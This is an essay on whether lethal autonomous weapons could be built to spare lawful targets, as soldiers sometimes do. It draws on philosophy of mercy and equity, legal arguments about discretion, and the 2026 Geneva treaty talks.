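The girl is easy to recognize. Her size would be enough to flag her, and her walk lasted long enough for someone to look at the pictures. Mégret begins his essay on child soldiers with a question from a conference: would you agree to a drone strike on a child someone had judged a grave security threat? The overseer would have to answer that question about a particular child on a screen, and many people would say no.

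Any system that refers only special cases to a person would miss the signaller on the road, because he is plainly an adult in uniform with a carbine. Even the corporal saw no reason to hesitate until he took off his helmet. A list of features to flag has the same weakness as a list of people to spare, because somebody has to think of "singing" in advance. Wood's version avoids this by referring every killing, so somebody would consider the signaller, though not necessarily at the moment he began to sing.

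Nallur warns that adding humans to automated decisions may not be practical on a large scale. If 1,000 machines each referred five people an hour, and each case took a minute, about 84 overseers could handle them all, which looks manageable. But Lussu needed much longer than a minute to change his mind, and an overseer reviewing 60 cases an hour would probably come to approve most of them by habit. Referral also fails whenever the enemy jams the link.

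### Learning from human judgments

A trained model doesn't need a list, because its makers show it many situations and what people said they would do in each, and it learns to predict the answer in new ones. Nallur describes an early program for medical ethics that worked a little like this. It derived general rules from training cases, aiming for ones that trained medical ethicists would accept. It then advised nurses on questions such as whether to try again to persuade a patient who had refused an antibiotic. The nurse could ignore the advice, and nobody ever tested the system in a hospital.

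A model trained on soldiers' judgments would probably have held its fire on the mountaintop. Hardly anyone says they would shoot a five-year-old, so the training examples would not need to include one with goats. The model might even have spared the signaller if it had learned from its examples that people soften towards someone who sings or smokes, but it would have had to detect those details. Nallur makes this point about a related method, in which a machine learns from rewards and can learn only from what it can observe.

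The examples would be hard to collect, because soldiers who spare a lawful target rarely report it. Researchers could ask people what they would do, but their answers may be a poor guide to how they would act in combat. People also disagree about when to spare a target. When Trevelyan let a German soldier go at Anzio, his sergeant thought he was wrong. The designers would have to decide what the model should do when the people it learns from disagree.

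Suppose again that soldiers would spare 2 per cent of 1,000 lawful targets. The machine could do what most soldiers would do with each target, or it could copy the proportions, holding fire three times in ten if three soldiers in ten would. How many people it spares depends on how the soldiers' mercy is spread:

| How soldiers' mercy is spread | Spared if the machine follows the majority | Spared if it copies the proportions |
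|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of soldiers would spare any given target | 0 | About 20 |
| 40 per cent would spare each of 50 targets, and none the rest | 0 | About 20 |
| Every soldier would spare the same 20 targets, and none the rest | 20 | 20 |

A machine that follows the majority spares only the people most soldiers would spare, such as small children. It would not show Trevelyan's restraint if most soldiers agree with the sergeant. A machine that holds fire in the same proportion of cases as soldiers did would save as many people, but it would decide partly by chance whether to fire, and few armies would buy such a weapon.

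### Rules that come after the surprise

Scharre's team wrote its own rule only after the girl had gone, which was to catch the next visitor and search for a radio. The rule was sensible for her case. If the singing goatherd on the ridge came later, as Scharre's account to 80,000 Hours suggests, it was little use with him, because Scharre cleared him by listening, without a search. Canada's doctrine also followed experience, in this case encounters with armed children.

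The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives a general reason for this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but a dictionary can't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because whoever made the rule was thinking of keeping the park quiet and never weighed that against children's fun. Hart says that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims stay partly unsettled until an unexpected case forces them to choose. They could provide for everything beforehand only in a world with a limited number of features, all known.

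A ban on shooting anyone who appears to be a child has similarly unclear limits. The Taliban might send a grown man with the understanding of a five-year-old around the mountain with a radio. The ban should cover him if it exists because children don't know what they are doing, but not if it exists because they are small and look helpless. The designers may never have asked themselves which reason they had in mind.

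Hart did not think this makes rules useless. Most cases, including the girl's, fall within their clear centre. Designers who know that the edge is unclear can at least program the machine to hold fire there, accepting that it will sometimes hold fire when it should have shot.

In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a clear rule can still give the wrong answer. Laws must be general, he says, and some matters are too varied for any general statement to get right. Equity means correcting the law in such cases by deciding as the lawgiver would have decided had he been there. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

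This describes the girl better than the signaller. The people who wrote the rules on direct participation would probably have made an exception for a five-year-old if they had stood on that mountain. The drafters of the rule on enemy soldiers surely knew that soldiers are young and sometimes sing, and they allowed attacks on them anyway. The corporal is therefore declining to use a permission the rule gives her, not correcting a mistake in it. Aristotle's account covers her too, because he says that an equitable person will take less than his share even when the law is on his side.

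Programs with fixed rules have trouble with both kinds of case. Nallur says that a designer must choose the rules beforehand, and that the resulting machine copes badly with situations nobody anticipated. Another program in Nallur's survey can reason with several ethical theories at once, but a person has to write its causal model, and the program can't revise that model when the surroundings change. The trained model comes closest to the lead ruler because it can adapt to a case nobody described, but it may adapt wrongly, and its makers would find out only afterwards.

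*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) makes a stricter claim, using a case in which a right answer exists but no computer can be sure of finding it. An engineer of doubtful character has written the software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the program could ever send a train into a group of workers, and otherwise release her. The robot has the full code. But Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever carry out a particular instruction, so any robot will fail on some programs.

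The proof is sound but has little bearing on the signaller, because it is about computation. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better with the code. Their result matters more to whoever has to check a weapon, because no general test can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever fire on a child. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will never do so if they keep it simple enough, which is a reason to prefer a plain ban to a complex model.

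### Mercy under a rule

Even if engineers managed to write a rule that picked out every lawful target a decent soldier would spare, some philosophers would deny that a machine following it was showing mercy. Its lack of feeling would be only one of their reasons.

Jeffrie Murphy described the difficulty as it applies to judges in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If a judge gives a lighter sentence because the offender was less to blame than most, the offender gets what he deserves, which is justice. If she goes lower than that, she departs from justice, which she has no right to do because the penalty is not hers to waive. A judge's mercy therefore looks either unnecessary or wrong. Murphy finds a clearer place for mercy in private dealings, where a creditor can let a poor man off his debt because the money is the creditor's own.

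Martha Nussbaum takes a kinder view of the merciful judge in her essay "Equity and Mercy" (1993). Drawing on Aristotle's idea of equity and on the Roman philosopher Seneca, she argues that a judge who follows an offender's whole life, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will see how hard circumstances made it for him to behave well. The judge may then punish him less than his offence warrants, even after finding that he did it and was at fault. Nussbaum thinks this mercy comes from the same attention to the particular person that good judging requires, so she does not regard it as a lapse or a private favour.

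On Murphy's account, a machine ordered to spare small children gives them only what the orders entitle them to. For Nussbaum, what matters is whether anyone attended to the particular child. A rule can require a judge to be lenient, but it can't replace her attention to the particular case.

Neither philosopher was writing about snipers, and their accounts fit these cases only loosely. The Austrian officer Lussu spared had done nothing wrong, and nobody was punishing him. Lussu resembles the creditor in that he gave up a shot he was free to take. But the shot was not entirely his to give up, because his men would bear the risk if the officer came back. Nussbaum's account fits the girl's case better, since Scharre's reasons for sparing her are about her age and circumstances.

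The puzzle shows that a machine's restraint might need another name, such as compliance or justice, not that a machine can't spare people. The officer Lussu spared would have survived just the same if a line of code had saved him instead of Lussu's fellow feeling. If following a rule disqualifies an act from being mercy, it disqualifies soldiers' acts as well. By that standard, a sniper who holds fire because his orders protect children isn't showing mercy either, but the children are no worse off.

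Some of the mercy may also have shifted from the soldier to the state. The permission to shoot belongs first to the state, so the state can waive it, as Murphy's creditor can waive a debt. A bank that announces it will no longer collect debts below £100 gives up money it could have had, even though nobody there has met the debtors. A government that forbids its machines to shoot soldiers who are eating or bathing similarly gives up lawful shots.

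A related difficulty is supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires. J.O. Urmson complained in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) that moral philosophers sorted actions into the required, the permitted and the forbidden, which left no place for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Arkin's governor uses the same three categories. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has made a similar complaint about robots. He argues that emphasizing legal obligation is a reasonable start but not enough, and that most formal logics of duty are too limited to express the rest of morality.

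Engineers could rank the permitted actions so that holding fire scores higher than shooting when sparing the target would do little harm to the mission. But a machine that always takes the highest-ranking action does only what its program requires, however kind the result. Engineers could instead program it to take that action only some of the time, which would make sparing people optional in a sense, but the machine would then kill some people even though sparing them ranked higher. If anybody goes beyond duty here, it is the designers or the government that instructs them.

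### Imitated restraint

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build a weapon that fully obeys the law and also imitates the restraint people show when they could lawfully fire. They see few signs that any state has concrete plans to build one, and doubt that states have much incentive to do so. A machine that copies soldiers' restraint may also copy their fear, hatred and desire for revenge. Designers could leave out examples of unlawful killing, but hatred may also affect which lawful targets a soldier chooses not to spare.

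The concession weakens their argument about force more than their argument about choice. They fear that machines will use all the force the law permits, and a machine that often held its fire would not. They are less sure how such a machine would affect the second argument. Any act of restraint would itself be "pre-scripted and governed by algorithmic programming", so the machine would have no choice about sparing the signaller.

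"Pre-scripted" describes the ban on shooting children very well, but it fits the trained model less well. Nobody who built such a model would have decided what it should do about a singing signaller, and the officer who launched it could not say whether the signaller would live. That would depend on what the signaller did in the last few seconds, as it did with the corporal. The program and the camera images together may still determine the outcome, but the corporal's upbringing and the boy's voice may also have determined what she did, and Shany and Shereshevsky don't rest their case on proving otherwise. They give considerable weight to what people can believe, and an enemy who knew that these machines sometimes let men go could believe that he might be spared.

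Their argument is also about the soldier's own power to refuse, which better programming does not preserve, because when the machine spares the signaller, no corporal has chosen to lower her rifle.

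## Should it be written down, and who should decide?

The corporal who lowered her rifle decided for her whole platoon in a few seconds. A defence ministry writing a rule for its machines would have months to consult lawyers, talk to soldiers who have met children with radios, and try the rule on past cases before anyone's life depended on it. The officials writing it would not be exhausted or grieving for a friend killed that morning, as a soldier might be.

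Calm people are not always more merciful, though. Until he saw a man with a cigarette, Lussu thought it was his duty to fire. A committee that never saw the cigarette would probably have put enemy officers near the top of its target list. Deciding beforehand therefore does more to protect people whom soldiers might kill out of fear or anger than to protect those they would spare on sight.

A written rule can also treat people equally, whereas soldiers may favour those who look like themselves. But the categories in a rule can be unfair too. Article 36 pointed out in 2019 that the criteria for American drone strikes on groups of unidentified men gave civilian men of military age less protection than other civilians. A rule that spared all women would be similarly unfair, because it would protect a woman firing artillery but not a male clerk in uniform.

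Investigators can read a machine's written rule for holding fire, run it on thousands of invented scenes and compare the results with the machine's log, whereas they can only ask a soldier for her reasons. Armies keep most of their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders may never be able to make these checks, but a government could assign them to inspectors with security clearance.

The argument from responsibility seems stronger. A minister who signs or rejects a rule sparing child scouts has to answer for the soldiers or children who die as a result. Without a rule, that responsibility falls on a nineteen-year-old soldier, who may also face a court martial if his superiors disagree with his decision.

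### What a rule does to everyone else

A rule that machines never shoot small children would give an enemy who knew of it a reason to send them, but soldiers' reluctance to shoot children already does that. Whoever sent the girl with the goats presumably expected the Americans not to shoot her. A written rule adds to the incentive only if the enemy expects the machine to spare children more reliably than soldiers do. If he thinks soldiers would spare 95 child scouts in 100 (an invented figure), a perfect rule raises that to 100. The rule would add more where soldiers are frightened or hate the local people. Keeping it secret would not help for long, because the enemy can watch what the machine does. How much either kind of restraint affects the use of children is unknown. But to remove the incentive, an army would have to let its machines shoot children until the enemy stopped sending them,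 and even that might not work, because a group that takes children by force may not mind losing them.

The people who write a rule seldom run the risks it creates. Lussu shared the danger from the officer he spared. An official who orders a sentry machine to spare scouts works at a desk, while the soldiers asleep below the ridge bear the risk, much as troops in Afghanistan bore the risks of General McChrystal's directive. The army could at least tell the soldiers relying on a machine what it won't do, so that they can post their own guard. It could also keep the rules that spare the most enemy soldiers for machines that aren't guarding anyone.

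If a minimum is written down, people may do no more than it requires. If the rule protects children under twelve, a programmer may conclude that a thirteen-year-old boy can be attacked, and an operator who would have hesitated may assume that somebody senior has already thought about it. Article 36 describes a similar risk, in which an army might clear civilians out of an area so that its machines can safely attack whoever remains. People who turn up there may then have to show they aren't targets, although the law puts that burden on the attacker.

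### Leaving it to each government

A state can act fastest by writing the decision into its own rules of engagement and building those rules into the weapon. No other country has to agree, and the rules can suit the place. For example, a machine on a mountain border can be programmed to spare herders, a rule that a machine at sea doesn't need.

The United States and Russia both favor this arrangement, though not because they want to spare more people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, the United States would largely leave individual states to impose controls that fit the laws of war. In a machine-made transcript of a September meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate similarly wanted each state to choose the forms and methods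 of human control. Austria's delegate warned at that meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

A new government can delete the rules on restraint that an earlier one wrote, whether for soldiers or for machines. But a sergeant who learned patience under McChrystal may keep some of it after his orders change, while a software update can remove restraint completely from every machine in the army overnight. The Pentagon's speeches suggest that restraint in the American forces now depends more on the soldiers than on the rules. If so, this would be the wrong time to make it depend on the rules instead.

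### A duty to decide each case

A second possibility is to keep a person at the point of attack. Besides time and a working link, that person needs to know what is going on, as the ICRC (2019) pointed out.

Some lawyers think the law already requires this person. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because attackers have a duty to exercise discretion. Lieblich presented the argument to government delegates in Geneva in April 2016.

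The older laws of war treated a conflict as a struggle between two collective enemies, in which neither side owed anything to the other's citizens as individuals. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that most wars now pit a powerful state against an armed group, often in a place where no working government protects the inhabitants. In their view, the attacker decides the inhabitants' fate much as a government decides matters for its own people, so the basic rules for government officials should also apply to the attacker.

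One of those rules requires officials who have a choice in how to use a power to consider each case on its facts. They may not bind themselves beforehand, which lawyers call fettering their discretion. Additional Protocol I already tells armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, reads this as a duty to keep judging until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon can't do that, because at that moment it carries out what programmers decided long before. He calls this "bound discretion" and thinks it arbitrary even when a particular attack turns out well, because it denies the person targeted individual consideration and because fixed patterns of decision will do badly in the long run in a setting as changeable as war.

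Lieblich supports the ban on fettering with a British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which is less strict than he needs. A government department refused grants for any item costing under £25, and British Oxygen had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. The judges held that a department could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an army may write strict rules for its weapons, but someone must be willing to consider new circumstances, such as the signaller taking off his helmet.

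Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, the American lawyers who defended autonomous weapons in 2013, reply that people do exercise discretion, but earlier, when they program the machine and when a commander decides to launch it. Lieblich answers that deciding earlier is what he objects to. He adds that if the commander can foresee exactly how the weapon will behave, it is too simple to meet the law's complex standards, and if she can't, she hasn't really judged what it will do.

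The dilemma applies to a crowded town, but much less to a desert containing only enemy tanks, where a simple, predictable machine might satisfy the law. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons in such places today, so Lieblich underrates this exception when he says such places are too rare in modern war to matter much. He also objects to programming the machine to stop whenever a case is complicated, because somebody has to judge which cases are complicated.

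Nobody thinks artillery is unlawful because a shell can't be called back once fired. Lieblich replies that circumstances will hardly change in the seconds before it lands. A landmine may wait for years, and he accepts that this counts against landmines. He thinks a more sophisticated weapon may be more dangerous in this respect, because a commander knows that a mine can't judge and places it accordingly, but she may leave the judgment to a machine that seems capable of it.

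Lieblich designed the duty for civilians, and it fits the girl's case well. It is harder to apply to enemy soldiers, because if the law lets an army kill them simply for being soldiers, there is nothing left to weigh. He argues that the usual moral reason for that permission is that soldiers are dangerous, and that if danger matters at all, someone must still use judgement, at least to check that a soldier hasn't surrendered. He also cites the lawyers who want a duty to capture, and admits that this is partly an argument about what the law might become.

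Even a duty that covered the signaller would guarantee only that an officer considered his case, without hearing from him. She could consider it properly, have him shot, and still have done her duty. The duty also wouldn't protect the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value, because an official must use a power for the purpose for which the law gave it, and "sheer whim" isn't such a purpose.

Lieblich's principle is also hard to reconcile with merciful rules, since a ban on shooting children fetters discretion too. The child wouldn't object to that, but the soldiers below the ridge might, if she has gone to fetch armed men and the machine isn't allowed to consider it. But Lieblich concludes only that people should make the final decision to kill, and a rule that can only block a shot leaves that decision with them. An army could therefore write down whom its machines must never shoot and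 still keep a person who can choose to spare others.

The whole argument applies only while machines lack what Lieblich calls metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on their own reasoning. In 2016 he had pre-programmed algorithms in mind. "Bound", like Shany and Shereshevsky's "pre-scripted", describes a trained model less well, though it isn't clear that responding to new facts is enough to count as discretion.

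### No machines aimed at people

A treaty could require some restraint from both sides at once. The broadest version under serious discussion comes from the ICRC, which has asked states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings. Peter Maurer, then its president, said the ban was needed both on ethical grounds, to safeguard humanity, and to uphold the rules that protect civilians and fighters who are out of the fight. A machine that never broke those rules would remove the second reason for a ban but not the ethical one.

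In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed the call. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they also want to outlaw weapons whose effects the operator can't predict. It quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On 3 December, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban, for the reason given in its title. Elsewhere the ICRC has linked this argument to mercy, which it says only humans can show.

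Such a ban avoids nearly all the trouble of writing mercy into a program, because no one has to define a child, measure a threat or foresee that a cigarette might matter. The girl, the signaller and Lussu's officer would all be safe from the machine, but the army could still send a rifleman or a drone with a pilot. The ban preserves the chance that the rifleman or pilot will hold fire, though nobody knows how large that chance is.

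The ICRC (2026) defends acting early by citing past weapons bans. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before armies had used them widely. They first restricted anti-personnel mines, then prohibited them fully after the harm was plain. Mines are the closer parallel, since armies already had them and wanted them. The precedent is not entirely encouraging, because the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently withdrew because they fear Russia. Drones in Ukraine already choose targets, so it is probably too late for a ban as early as the one on lasers.

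The main objection is that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if machines shot fewer civilians than soldiers do. Lieblich, who opposes the weapons, thinks people who object on principle must admit this. Russia's delegate made a version of this argument in September, saying the weapons already have big advantages for respecting the laws of war. That is a prediction about careful use, and a government at war has an interest in making it. Still, the argument can't be dismissed for a machine that has passed honest tests.

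Article 36 supports the ban but considers it too narrow on its own. A machine that attacks only vehicles also kills the people inside them, so the ban would not protect Lussu's officer if he were smoking in the cab of a lorry. Some governments might welcome this gap. A German army paper from 2019 expressed particular concern about weapons meant mainly for use against people, but excluded those meant mainly for use against projectiles, aircraft, tanks or ships. The ban could also be hard to enforce, because a designer could program the machine to look for rifles and say that it was aimed at objects, even though it would still attack the people carrying them.

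### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of Saturday the 21st.

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swiss press report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one. Israel had also resisted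 a timetable before the conference, according to Bot Mutiny, and Britain had not joined the 50 states that called for a strict mandate in October.

Løvold describes how the text weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, but by Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark text that someone objects to. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone there seemed to understand. At about two in the morning states were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly had no authority from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

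So states have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and they have not settled whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does go a little further than the previous one, from 2023, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text. Løvold thinks that states that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s.

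### Whether the drafts go beyond the law

The text that states had been working on mostly restates existing law. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the convention's expert group on these weapons, would in its December 2025 version prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, can't distinguish civilians, or can't otherwise comply with the law. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure compliance with international law, so a person who judged that the signaller was a lawful target would have met this requirement.

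Three phrases might reach further. The first repeats an old principle that where no treaty applies, combatants as well as civilians remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". That could make an officer hesitate, but a program couldn't apply it until somebody turned it into code. The second is that states should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", which are not specified. The third is that they should restrict the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would prevent their use against soldiers, which is close to the ICRC's ban. But the stated purpose is to protect civilians and their property, so a government could easily read it as allowing military targets of every kind, including soldiers.

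Delegations had little opportunity to add anything firmer. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported early in 2026 that the chair was urging them not to suggest new ideas. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, complained that states had not dealt with weapons aimed at people, and that focusing on legal compliance risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

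The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after what Austria called fundamental last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, again linked human judgement to compliance with the law when he summarised the result for delegates, and did not mention sparing people whom the law allows an army to kill. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no standard beyond existing law.

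Thöni told the AFP news agency that he expects the next two years to settle which weapons the laws of war can forbid and which they can only regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Those laws permit shooting the signaller, so a rule that spared him would have to come from outside them.
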